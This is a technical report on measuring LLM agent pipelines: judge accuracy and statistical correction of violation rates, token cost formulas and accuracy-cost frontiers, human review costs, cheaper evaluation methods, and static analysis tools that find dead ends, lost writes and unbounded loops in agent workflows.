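The annotators also changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Some had overlooked real errors, but others may have deferred to a confident explanation. This is a reason to collect human labels before showing people the judge's verdict. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the two human groups reviewed the same 104 runs, which the researchers had selected partly because they were hard to judge. One group found that 13.5% of the benchmark's verdicts were wrong,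 and the other found 20.2%.

People disagree more when they judge the process. Rosset and colleagues' annotators had a κ of only 0.36 to 0.45 on whether the agent had worked well. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher agreement among trained annotators who spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, with a κ of 0.94 on whether a step completed a subgoal and 0.87 on whether it made progress. The paper's best judge nearly matched people on subgoal completion (an F1 score of 94 compared with 98) but was far behind on progress (75 compared with 94).

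A sound validation study gives people and the judge the same evidence. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs from five agent configurations. They saw the same instructions and database changes as the judge, but not its verdicts. This tests how well the judge interprets the evidence, but people and the judge can still agree on a wrong verdict if the evidence is incomplete. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their runs, one of their judges found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

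### How judge error distorts a rate

The judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 140 of the shop's 1,000 runs, although only 50 break the rule, so the raw rate is 14% instead of 5%. About two in three flags (95 of 140) are false because there are 19 times as many clean runs as violations.

A small sample that people have labelled can correct the rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which give the corrected rate:

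true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 5%. The method assumes that the human labels are correct. When violations are rare, it is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated specificity. If the sample gives a specificity of 88% instead of 90%, the corrected rate drops to 2.6%, and at 92% it rises to 7.3%. With 200 randomly chosen labels, an error of two points is quite likely.

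*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tests another correction, prediction-powered inference. Its basic form takes the judge's rate over all runs and adds the average human verdict minus the average judge verdict in the labelled sample. If people find violations in 5% of a random sample and the judge flags 14% of the same sample, the correction is −9 percentage points.

With a judge this noisy, however, the basic form gives a less precise rate than the 200 human labels alone (a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with 1.5). The shop would get a more precise estimate by using the judge's flags to select runs for human review. A clerk could check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, and the shop would weight the two violation rates by each group's share of all runs, 14% and 86%. If the clerk finds 32 violations in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate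 is 0.14 × 0.32 + 0.86 × 0.01, or 5.3%, with a standard error of roughly 1 point.

Comparing two pipelines requires a separate sample for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for both can reverse the result. Suppose pipeline A breaks the rule in 6% of runs and pipeline B in 4%, but B writes longer emails, which the judge wrongly flags more often. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, while its specificity is 95% for A and 90% for B. It then flags 10.1% of A's runs and 13.2% of B's. If the shop applies the average specificity of 92.5% to both, it estimates that A breaks the rule in 3.2% of runs and B in 6.9%, and picks A, the worse pipeline.

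### Where a rule can replace a judge

Suitability depends most on judges because many of its requirements concern meaning, such as whether an email describes the policy fairly or an agent understood what the customer asked for. Efficiency comes mainly from timings and counts. Quality can be checked against correct answers in a test set, though in live operation it often needs a judge too. People agree least on judgments of process, and judges also have the most trouble with them.

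Some of these requirements don't need a judge. Rabanser and colleagues used an LLM to check four safety constraints on customer service agents, including identity verification and correct transaction amounts. Ordinary code can check both if the trace includes the tool calls with their arguments and results.

The most common failure in Dong and colleagues' sample, with 36 of the 122 genuine failures, was an agent repeating an action although nothing on the screen changed. They suggest a rule for this failure but did not test a script that applies it. A simple script could find these cases, as it could repeated tool calls, though a page that is still loading could cause false alarms.

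A requirement can often be split between code and a judge. For the refund email, code can extract the amount and compare it with the payment confirmation, so the judge only has to decide whether the explanation is accurate and clear. The parts that code checks no longer need a correction for judge error, but the code should be tested on valid work that looks unusual, because that is what the benchmark scripts most often rejected.

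## Measurements of cost, time and human review

Efficiency is harder to measure than it looks, even though traces of model and tool calls contain token counts and timings. Token prices depend on how the model used the tokens, and runs of the same pipeline on the same task often differ in cost by a factor of two. The traces also leave out the time people spend checking the work, which can cost far more than the run.

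### From tokens to dollars

A model provider may charge four different prices. Fresh input is text that the model processes at the ordinary rate. A cache write is input that the provider stores for later calls, and a cache read is stored input that a later call uses again at a steep discount. Output, the text that the model generates, has the highest price. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a model call as:

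cost = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O

I is the total number of input tokens, including cached ones. R, W and O are the numbers of cache-read, cache-write and output tokens, and each p is the price per token of the corresponding kind. The model cost of the run is the sum of the costs of its calls.

Take the refund run that fetched the same order record forty times. Its calls processed 430,000 input tokens, but only 20,500 of these were new: the first prompt of 1,000 tokens and 39 results of 500 tokens each. Suppose the harness writes every new token to the cache once and reads it from there afterwards, and the calls generate 2,000 tokens of output. With typical prices, the run costs 23 cents:

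| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 0 | $3.00 | $0.000 |
| Cache reads | 409,500 | $0.30 | $0.123 |
| Cache writes | 20,500 | $3.75 | $0.077 |
| Output | 2,000 | $15.00 | $0.030 |
| Total | 432,000 | | $0.230 |

Without a cache, the same run would cost $1.32.

Small mistakes in the formula change the result a lot. For Claude models, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts only the cache reads from the token total and then adds the cost of cache writes. If the total includes the written tokens, this charges for them twice and brings the refund run to $0.29. For GPT-5, the paper prices cached tokens at 20% of the fresh input price, although the price list it quotes sets 10%. A script that counted the cache reads twice, at the full input price, would report $2.55 for the refund run, eleven times the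 true cost.

### The accuracy-cost frontier

Suppose the shop can choose between four agents:

| Agent | Cost per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.20 | 60% |
| B | $0.50 | 80% |
| C | $0.35 | 65% |
| D | $0.40 | 58% |

Agent D is a poor choice because A costs less and succeeds more often. The other three form the accuracy-cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, because no cheaper agent is as accurate as any of them. A stricter version of the frontier also excludes C, because the shop could send half of its requests to A and half to B at random, pay the same average of $0.35 per task as for C, and have 70% of the tasks succeed.

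*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses this stricter version. HAL covers nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. One harness runs all the agents on hundreds of virtual machines and records every model call with its tokens and cost. The first results came from 21,730 task attempts with nine models and cost about $40,000.

Expensive models were rarely worth their price on these benchmarks. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier in only one of the nine, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it in seven. The harness also mattered. On a web navigation test, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

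The frontier moves when prices change, even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues used dollars, and in three when they used tokens. A team that stores token counts can redraw the frontier after a price change without rerunning the agents.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. They write in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. HAL ran very few configurations more than once, so chance probably explains some of the gains and losses. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use extra reasoning better.

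### Inconsistent bills and uncertain gains

Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 records from HAL's public traces, each covering one run on one task, and recalculated the costs with a single price list. They could compare the recalculated and published costs for 333 runs. The median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00, but in 5% of runs the published cost was at least five times the recalculated cost, and in the worst case it was 11.7 times.

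The worst discrepancy was a run listed at $489.29 that cost $41.76 when recalculated. Its token totals suggest that the logging software counted cached tokens twice. Most of the fivefold differences may not be mistakes. HAL priced 16 runs of o3 at the rates before OpenAI's price cut, which were correct at the time but make the model look expensive beside others priced later. The recalculated costs leave out hosting, external tools and human review, and some are less reliable because the logs lack details of the cache.

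Accuracy is less certain than cost on the cost-accuracy frontier. Srinivasan and Menzies drew the frontier for seven benchmarks and tested each step from one agent to the next more expensive one. In 27 of the 35 steps, the gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. On a version of SWE-bench with 48 tasks, the most accurate run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference in score was not statistically significant.

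Small benchmarks can detect only large differences between agents. If one agent solves m tasks that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. An agent therefore needs a lead of at least six tasks to pass the usual 5% threshold, or 12.5 percentage points on a benchmark of 48 tasks. In practice, the lead has to be larger because each agent solves some tasks that the other fails. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference on this benchmark, the true gap must be about 21 percentage points. On USACO, a larger benchmark of 307 programming problems, all four frontier steps were significant.

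A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real and large. Srinivasan and Menzies could rule out a difference of more than ten points for only 4.8% of the pairs of SWE-bench runs. These data don't show that the cheaper run is as good as the more expensive one, but it is worth testing on more tasks.

### Where the tokens go

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent's attempt at a task used over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. Nearly all of the extra tokens were input, because the harness resends the whole history with every call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars in every phase. The cost of individual calls jumped when the agent read new files, ran tests or wrote long scripts.

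In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found a different split with the model Kimi K3. Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Fresh input made up another 13.4% of the cost, and cache reads about a third. The two studies used different models, prices and harnesses, so neither split is a general rule, and a team should calculate its own split before deciding what to cut. In Smékal's setting, shortening the prompt would save little, while making fewer calls would reduce all three costs.

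For his main experiment, Smékal wrote twelve descriptions of each of five programming tasks, from a full specification to a bare summary of what the user needs. He ran each description 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 2,700 runs. Cutting the full specification to the summary raised the cost by 29.7% on average, but the increase was 13% on one task and 115% on another. Removing single sections made little difference, except that agents needed 7% more turns without concrete examples of the required behaviour.

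Reasoning effort had a larger effect. The typical run cost $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at the maximum. On four of the five tasks, agents succeeded in at least 98% of attempts across the three levels combined, so the success rate at low effort must have been at least 94%. For these tasks, most of the extra spending produced no improvement that the tests measured.

### How much identical runs differ

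Bai and colleagues report that the most expensive of four identical runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but that runs on the same task can differ by a factor of 30. Smékal gives a geometric standard deviation of 1.34 for the cost of identical runs, so about two thirds of runs cost between roughly 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount.

The last two figures roughly agree when converted to the same measure. If costs follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the highest and lowest of four runs are on average 2.06 standard deviations apart on that scale. Smékal's figure therefore gives a ratio of 1.34^2.06, or about 1.8, between the highest and lowest costs, close to the factor of two in the other study.

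The factor of 30 describes the most extreme case. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 tasks, which gives 4,000 sets of four runs. If every set varied as much as Smékal's runs, the widest gap in any set would be roughly a factor of five or six. So some tasks or models must be much less predictable, unless the 30-fold difference is between runs of different models, which the wording allows. The factor of two is a better guide when budgeting for an ordinary task, and a spending limit on each run protects against the extremes.

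Agents are poor at predicting their own costs. When Bai and colleagues asked models to inspect a task and estimate the tokens they would need, the estimates correlated at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to underestimate. Predicting from a trial run works better. Smékal predicted the cost of a new task under 32 combinations of description and effort, using the pattern from four other tasks. The median error was 161% without running the new task and 36% after a single run at low effort, which cost 11 cents. He still had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of cases.

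### Time and memory

HAL doesn't compare agents on speed, because running hundreds of evaluations at once causes delays that a normal user wouldn't experience. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) measured time and memory for two general-purpose agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. Both used GPT-4o mini and attempted the same 23 tasks.

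| | OpenClaw | NanoBot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 6 | 6 |
| Tasks at least partly completed | 6 | 10 |
| Median time | 34.1 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Median peak memory | 2,927 MiB | 136 MiB |

OpenClaw took 2.98 times as long and used 19.44 times as much memory (geometric means of the ratios across tasks). Token bills don't show either difference, but a company that runs hundreds of agents at once has to pay for the memory.

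How much the time matters depends on the deadline. Within ten seconds, NanoBot had completed three tasks and OpenClaw one, but within 30 seconds each had completed five. Salman and colleagues also counted the tasks on which one system did at least as well as the other while using no more time or memory. NanoBot won on 18 tasks, but both systems had failed ten of those. A system that gave up immediately on every task would do well by this measure, although a quick failure does waste less than a slow one.

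The comparison is between two complete setups, which also differed in tools and model settings. Each system attempted each task once, and one person graded the results knowing which system had produced them. The same researchers ran a larger test that included these 23 tasks, and there OpenClaw received a different grade on eight of them and NanoBot on ten. The sixfold tie could easily have come out differently, while the difference in memory occurred on every task.

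### Adding human review

The money spent on models can be a small part of what a result costs. Suppose a clerk's review takes $3 of working time per task, and each error costs $20 to put right. For agents A and B from the frontier example, the full cost per task is:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Run | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Review | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Errors | 40% × $20 = $8.00 | 20% × $20 = $4.00 |
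| Total | $11.20 | $7.50 |

Agent A is cheaper per run and per success ($0.33 compared with $0.63), but B is cheaper once the shop includes people's time. Both agents need the same review here, so B's advantage comes from making fewer errors. B costs $0.30 more per run and avoids one error in every five tasks, so it is the better choice whenever an error costs more than $1.50.

Review time can again change which agent is cheaper. If B wrote long, complicated replies that took $7 to check, its total would be $11.50, and A would be cheaper. The shop should also compare both agents with a clerk working alone. If the clerk can handle the whole request for $6, neither agent is worth using.

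The same calculation applies to the two SWE-bench runs. The more expensive run cost $2.85 more per task. If its 14.6-point lead is real, the extra expense is worthwhile only where a failed task costs more than about $19.50.

Reviewing every task isn't always worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer catches all errors, and an error costs $20 if caught and $50 if it reaches the customer. Each catch then saves $30, so a $3 review pays for itself if more than one task in ten is wrong. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, review and errors together cost an expected $4.00 per task with routine review and $2.50 without it. The shop might still review payments above a certain amount, where errors cost more.

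These examples use invented review costs because good measurements are scarce. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agents' costs, concludes that existing evaluation methods miss human review and don't track whether saving tokens creates more work for reviewers. Liu and Li found no study that measured agent cost, reliability and human effort together under matched conditions. The closest work they describe is GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that accounts for review and repair as well as the quality of the result.

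A randomised trial by METR shows why it is risky to assume that AI tools save time. In the trial, described by Salman and colleagues, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They expected AI tools from early 2025 to make them faster, but took 19% longer with them. The trial measured time for whole tasks, so it doesn't show how much of that time developers spent on review. A later METR study of newer tools suggested a speedup, but problems with participant selection and time recording prevented a firm estimate.

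A shop can measure its own review effort by recording when a clerk opens and closes each case, whether the clerk changed the result, and how long the correction took. If review times have a standard deviation as large as their mean, timing 100 reviews gives the mean to within about 20%. The shop should time each pipeline's reviews separately, since a cheaper pipeline may produce work that is harder to check.

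### Finding waste

Evaluators can see loops and repeated work within a single run. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, the expensive runs contained far more repeated views and edits of the same file. For some of the models that used the most tokens, about half of the file actions were on files the model had already opened or changed.

Detecting unstable spending requires comparing runs. Because costs are roughly log-normal, a z-score works better on the logarithm of the cost than on the cost itself. With Smékal's geometric standard deviation of 1.34, a limit of three standard deviations flags a run that costs more than 2.4 times (1.34³) the typical amount. The reference group must contain similar requests, or the monitor will mostly flag difficult ones. But difficulty is hard to judge in advance. In Bai and colleagues' study, about 7% of the tasks that experts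 expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

A redundant stage costs about the same in every run, so neither repeated runs nor z-scores reveal it. For example, the audit pipeline's cross-checking stage received no documents to compare, so everything spent on it was wasted. Finding such a stage, or the overhead of coordinating several agents, requires listing what each stage receives and how later stages use its output.

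Expensive work isn't necessarily wasteful. Liu and Li define spending as misaligned if a feasible alternative would achieve at least the same result at lower cost, or a better result at no greater cost. To test a single step, an evaluator can replay the run without it:

contribution of a step = value of the original run − value of the run without the step

If the shop replays the refund run with one lookup instead of forty and the outcome is the same, the other 39 were unnecessary. Each version needs more than one replay, as when testing a correction to a failed run.

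The value of a step has to include suitability, because otherwise the identity check would look like waste whenever the customer is honest. Removing one step at a time can also mislead. If two stages each fetch the order record and either copy is enough, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem useless even though removing both would break the run.

Evidence that is easier to gather can suggest which steps to test. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that used tools to verify their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and the agents may have verified more often when the work was going well, but it is a reason not to cut verification just because it adds calls. In Bai and colleagues' study, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest and then levelled off, so unusually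 high spending did not indicate higher accuracy.

Liu and Li recommend comparing repairs with a fresh attempt on an equal budget. An agent that spends another dollar fixing a failed attempt may succeed, but it might have succeeded more often by starting again with the same dollar. Stopping failing attempts sooner would also save tokens, because models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

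### Cheaper evaluation

Evaluation itself has become expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 for testing each of three frontier models once on SWE-bench Verified. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that confirming a two-point improvement on this benchmark takes nine runs of each version. Comparing two versions would therefore cost about $13,000 even at the lowest of these prices.

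EarlyEval saves money by stopping runs whose outcome is already predictable. It trains two classifiers on past runs by other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. After every step, they estimate the probability of each outcome. When either probability passes a threshold, the harness stops the run and records the predicted result.

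On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly. This saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens, and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. Across three benchmarks, it saved 13% to 26% of steps, with average errors of about one to two points. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing these errors, so a team that has to choose in advance may do somewhat worse.

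An error of one or two points is as large as many of the improvements teams want to detect, and Shi and colleagues advise against using the method for final scores. The method also needs a large collection of past runs with known outcomes, and it saved less when the harness was new to the classifiers, which is a drawback for a team that is changing its harness. Predictions of success were unreliable outside SWE-bench. Stopping a run also leaves its later stages untested. If the harness stopped a refund run after a correct payment decision, the evaluation would miss any false statement the agent would have made in the email.

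Another approach is to run fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that no agent solves, doesn't help rank them. In the statistical model behind the method, the information from a task with success rate p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Filtering tasks this way removed 44% to 70% of them on seven benchmarks and nearly preserved the agents' ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.94.

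The reduced set preserves the ranking of agents but not their scores, which became much harder to predict when the agents or harnesses were new. A team also needs five to ten full runs before it can select tasks, and the rule fails if few tasks are of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks qualified. Preserving the ranking is less useful if, as Srinivasan and Menzies found, many of the differences behind it could be due to chance. The rule would be harmful for regression tests because it drops tasks that agents nearly always solve, and the team needs to notice when a new version starts to fail one of them.

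Leaving out hard tasks can also distort cost estimates. Srinivasan and Menzies found that an attempt at one of the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a medium-difficulty task. Estimating the cost of the whole benchmark from medium tasks alone gave a figure 20% too low. A small random sample of tasks, used only to estimate cost, corrected this.

An evaluator choosing one agent from many can stop testing the weak ones early. In successive halving, every agent gets the same small budget, the worse half drops out, and the rest get more. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with the recorded results of 34 SWE-bench runs. Testing all of them on all 48 tasks cost $5,400. Making an acceptable choice 80% of the time cost $354 with successive halving, or 6.6% of the full cost, and $756 when all agents were tested on randomly chosen tasks. More complicated selection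 methods were not consistently better.

A choice is acceptable if the agent is affordable and its accuracy is not significantly different from that of the best affordable agent. On a benchmark where the agents' accuracies don't differ significantly, such as SciCode, any affordable agent qualifies. Even with a quarter of the full budget, successive halving picked the highest-scoring affordable SWE-bench agent only 60.5% of the time, though its choices scored on average just 1.4 points below that agent. The simulation also assumed that the evaluator knows the cost of each attempt in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, rather than cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven. With a very small budget, it can also eliminate an expensive agent before testing it.

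These methods save money on runs, which helps most when runs are expensive and grading is automatic. The refund shop, however, spends far more on the clerk's work than on runs. If it pays a clerk $10 to write the correct answer to a test request and then runs the request five times at 10 cents each, stopping runs early might save 13 cents out of $10.50. Selecting tasks of medium difficulty wouldn't reduce the clerk's work either, because the shop has to write and run all the requests before it knows which ones to keep.

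## Faults in the structure of the pipeline

A structural defect, such as a missing connection between two stages, exists before the first run, so a team can look for it in the code before it affects a customer. Bug reports show which of these defects are common, at least among those developers notice.

### Causes in bug reports

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) draws on 22,848 closed issues (public reports of problems and requests) from 21 open-source projects. A language model and then a researcher narrowed these down to 944 that concerned several agents working together. The paper identifies 540 causes from the discussions of these issues.

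| Cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 159 | 29.4% |
| Connection to tools | 63 | 11.7% |
| Memory | 60 | 11.1% |
| Fitting components together | 56 | 10.4% |
| Creating and starting agents | 56 | 10.4% |
| Communication between agents | 37 | 6.9% |
| Eight other causes | 109 | 20.2% |

Workflow causes include context lost between agents, handoffs that leave out data, and loops without a working stop condition. The study does not report a separate share for each cause, but it counts some of the problems that users described. Of the 944 issues, 62 (6.6%) were about coordination and handoffs, 42 (4.4%) about agents losing shared context, and 40 (4.2%) about steps running in the wrong order or similar errors.

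In one report, agents kept using the domain example.com instead of the one the user had specified. The harness hadn't passed the user's context to the tools, so they fell back on a default. In another, the code that prepared a handoff filtered out events that the next agent needed, and that agent produced no output. In a third, agents repeated their tasks in a loop, and the agent that should have combined their results never ran.

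The shares are less certain than their decimal places make them look. In a random sample of 500 issues, two researchers judged 102 to be relevant, or about 20%. At that rate, roughly 4,700 of all 22,848 issues would be relevant, five times the final 944. The language model missed about 20 of the 102 relevant issues, typically because the text didn't mention multi-agent concepts explicitly. The table may therefore over-represent reports by users who already suspected a problem between agents.

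Many of the projects in that study are frameworks, which other developers use to build agents. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) instead looked for bugs in the agents that developers had built. They read 4,341 forum posts and code samples and labelled 1,268 of them by type of bug, root cause, effect and affected component. Several of their categories describe faults in how the parts of an agent are connected. For example, a "prompting bug" can be a variable that never reaches the prompt, as when the refund pipeline loses its policy file. A "parsing bug" occurs when the model's output isn't in the format that the next piece of code expects.

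Some bugs occur only when the model behaves in a particular way and the harness handles that behaviour badly. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 255 of these among 3,037 widely discussed bug reports for two coding agents (Codex and Gemini CLI) and two frameworks (LangChain and CrewAI). In 108 of them (42%), the agent seemed to work normally but gave a wrong result without warning. Another 71 crashed the session, 34 produced an error message instead of an answer, 33 made the agent retry repeatedly, and 9 left it hanging.

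A handoff can also fail silently when an agent hands work to itself. When Codex's context grew too long, the harness replaced it with a short summary that didn't mention which files Codex had already edited. Codex then wrote a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. Checking the summary against a list of the edited files would have caught the omission.

### What bug reports leave out

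Silent faults are probably more common than these studies suggest, because someone has to notice a bug before reporting it. The audit pipeline's cross-checking stage, for example, approved every document, so a user would have had no reason to complain.

The researchers' filters also favour visible problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues kept only reports with enough discussion or a linked code change, which removed 73% of the bug reports in which the agent had called a model. Bugs that depend on a model's exact response are hard to reproduce, so they probably get less discussion. Rehman and colleagues used only closed issues from GitHub projects with at least 3,000 stars. Neither study covers companies' private pipelines. Islam and colleagues say that developers now often take their questions to chatbots, which leaves fewer public posts to study.

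Waste is easy to overlook because the answer may still be correct. Only 2.0% of the issues Rehman and colleagues studied were about performance, but the share of faults that waste time or tokens may be higher, since a redundant stage can run for years without anybody reporting it. Security problems made up 0.3%, or three issues, perhaps partly because people often report those privately.

### Dead ends and missing approvals

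Static analysis means analysing a program without running it. For pipelines, the first step is to extract a graph in which each stage is a node and each permitted transition is an arrow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for four frameworks. Extraction is easy when the framework has the developer declare every stage and connection. In other frameworks, the tool has to infer the connections, for example from the order of a task list.

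Suppose the shop decides that a manager must approve refunds above $200. A developer adds an approval stage after the policy stage but forgets to connect it to the payment stage. The developer also adds a fraud check that leads to payment but connects nothing to its input. Every test with a $48 kettle still succeeds, because small refunds go straight from the policy stage to payment.

Two searches of the graph reveal both mistakes, one following the arrows forwards from the customer's message and the other following them backwards from the end of the workflow.

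| Stage | Reachable from the start | Can reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Yes | Yes |
| Look up | Yes | Yes |
| Check policy | Yes | Yes |
| Manager approval | Yes | No |
| Fraud check | No | Yes |
| Refund | Yes | Yes |
| Reply | Yes | Yes |

The manager's approval is a dead end, and the fraud check never runs. Agentproof prints a path to each dead end, here from classification through look-up and policy to the approval stage. The backward search also finds groups of stages that pass work among themselves forever, even though each stage has an outgoing arrow.

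A similar search can test whether a pipeline can bypass an approval stage. The tool removes that stage from the graph and searches forwards again. If it can still reach the payment stage, the pipeline can pay without approval.

This test would not work for the refund pipeline's identity check, because the model calls the check as a tool inside the policy stage. The graph has no separate node for the check, and the model can skip it. If the shop makes the check its own stage, with an arrow to payment that the harness follows only when the check succeeds, the harness enforces the rule and evaluators can verify it from the graph.

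Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 small workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in five, with no false alarms. Ten workflows had no human approval step, but not all of them needed one. The paper reports 75% precision for this check, with one false alarm, which implies that three of the ten were clear omissions and six were debatable. Since the researchers chose the defects, these numbers don't measure how common such faults are in practice.

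The tool also identifies human steps in LangGraph, a widely used framework, by looking for the word "human" in the step's name. It would miss a step called "manager_review" and could accept one called "notify_human" that only sends a message.

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps. It converts a rule into a small state machine that records, for example, whether a draft email still needs review, then searches every combination of pipeline stage and machine state. In one workflow, this search revealed a missing review that ten simulated runs had not. However, someone still has to write the right rule. One of the paper's examples, "deploy approval", requires only that each deployment be followed by an approval before the next deployment, so a pipeline that deploys first and gets approval afterwards would satisfy it. In the refund pipeline, a rule of the same form would allow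 the identity check to come after the payment.

### Lost writes and wrongly ordered steps

A graph can be fully connected and still have faults that depend on how the framework runs it. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies 783 workflow bugs from 13 frameworks and estimates that only a quarter are visible from the connections alone. The paper's tool, APSIS, therefore adds information to the graph, such as which inputs a stage requires and what happens when two stages write to the same place.

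Suppose both the $48 kettle and the $12 pack of filters arrive damaged. To save time, the harness runs two copies of the policy stage in parallel, one for each item, and both write their result to a field called "refund amount". If the framework keeps only the latest value, the customer receives $12 or $48, depending on which copy finishes last, instead of the correct total of $60. APSIS reports a possible lost write when two stages can write to the same field, no path leads from either stage to the other, and the field has no rule for merging values. Here, declaring a rule that adds the values fixes the fault.

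By that definition, two alternative branches also count as simultaneous, even if each run takes only one of them, so the rule could cause false alarms. But it also found a real fault, a lost write in an example that Nvidia distributes with its agent toolkit, where parallel steps summarize parts of a batch. The program worked with small batches and failed only when two steps finished in the same round.

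APSIS looks for wrongly ordered steps in a similar way. If one stage reads stored data that another stage writes, there must be a path from the writing stage to the reading stage. Without one, the refund pipeline's reply stage might read the payment record before the payment stage has filled it in, and tell the customer that no refund was made. Another pattern finds requests for human approval that come before any agent has produced something to approve.

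Chen, Li and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and their 135 repaired versions. It detected 84% of the faults and raised false alarms on about 8% of the repaired versions. Using the connections alone, it would have detected only half of the faults. The frameworks' built-in checks found none. Three language models, asked to look for the same kinds of fault, detected 77% to 88% but flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired versions.

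These results apply only to faults that show up in a workflow graph, because the researchers excluded all others from the test. Half of the test workflows were faulty, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use. If only 5% were faulty, about two in three alarms would be false at the same error rates. But ordinary workflows might cause fewer false alarms than the repaired ones in the test, which closely resemble the faulty versions.

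APSIS also found 36 new bugs when run on more than 40 active open-source projects. The bugs were in 21 repositories (collections of a project's code), and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them. The paper doesn't give the total number of alarms in these projects, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

### Loops without a bound

Agents loop by design: they act, read the result and decide what to do next. This is dangerous when only the model can end the loop. Chen, Li and colleagues cite an incident in which an analysis agent and a verification agent kept passing work to each other and ran up a $47,000 bill in a single run.

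*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches source code for such loops. The tool first finds every loop in the program, including those that pass through tool calls and handoffs between agents. It keeps the loops that call a model or tool repeatedly, or that make the stored context grow. Then it checks whether a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of turns, applies to the whole loop.

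That last check matters because a limit can be in the wrong place. Suppose the look-up stage may call the order database at most five times per visit, but the policy stage can send an incomplete record back to it any number of times. If the record is sent back 20 times, the pipeline can make up to 105 database calls, including those from the first visit, without breaking the limit. The shop also needs to limit how many times a record can be sent back.

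In 6,549 repositories of Python agent projects, the tool reported 74 loops. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, and judged the other six to be false alarms, each with a limit that the tool hadn't recognized, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The most common confirmed fault, with 17 cases, was retrying after an error without a maximum number of attempts. Another 16 were loops of tool calls without a limit. In one of them, an assistant published by Nvidia asked the model again whenever its response was empty, adding a message to the context each time.

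To look for missed loops, the researchers checked 239 places that only a coding agent or a plain language model had flagged, and found that seven were real. The true number of missed loops could be higher, since all three methods may have overlooked the same ones.

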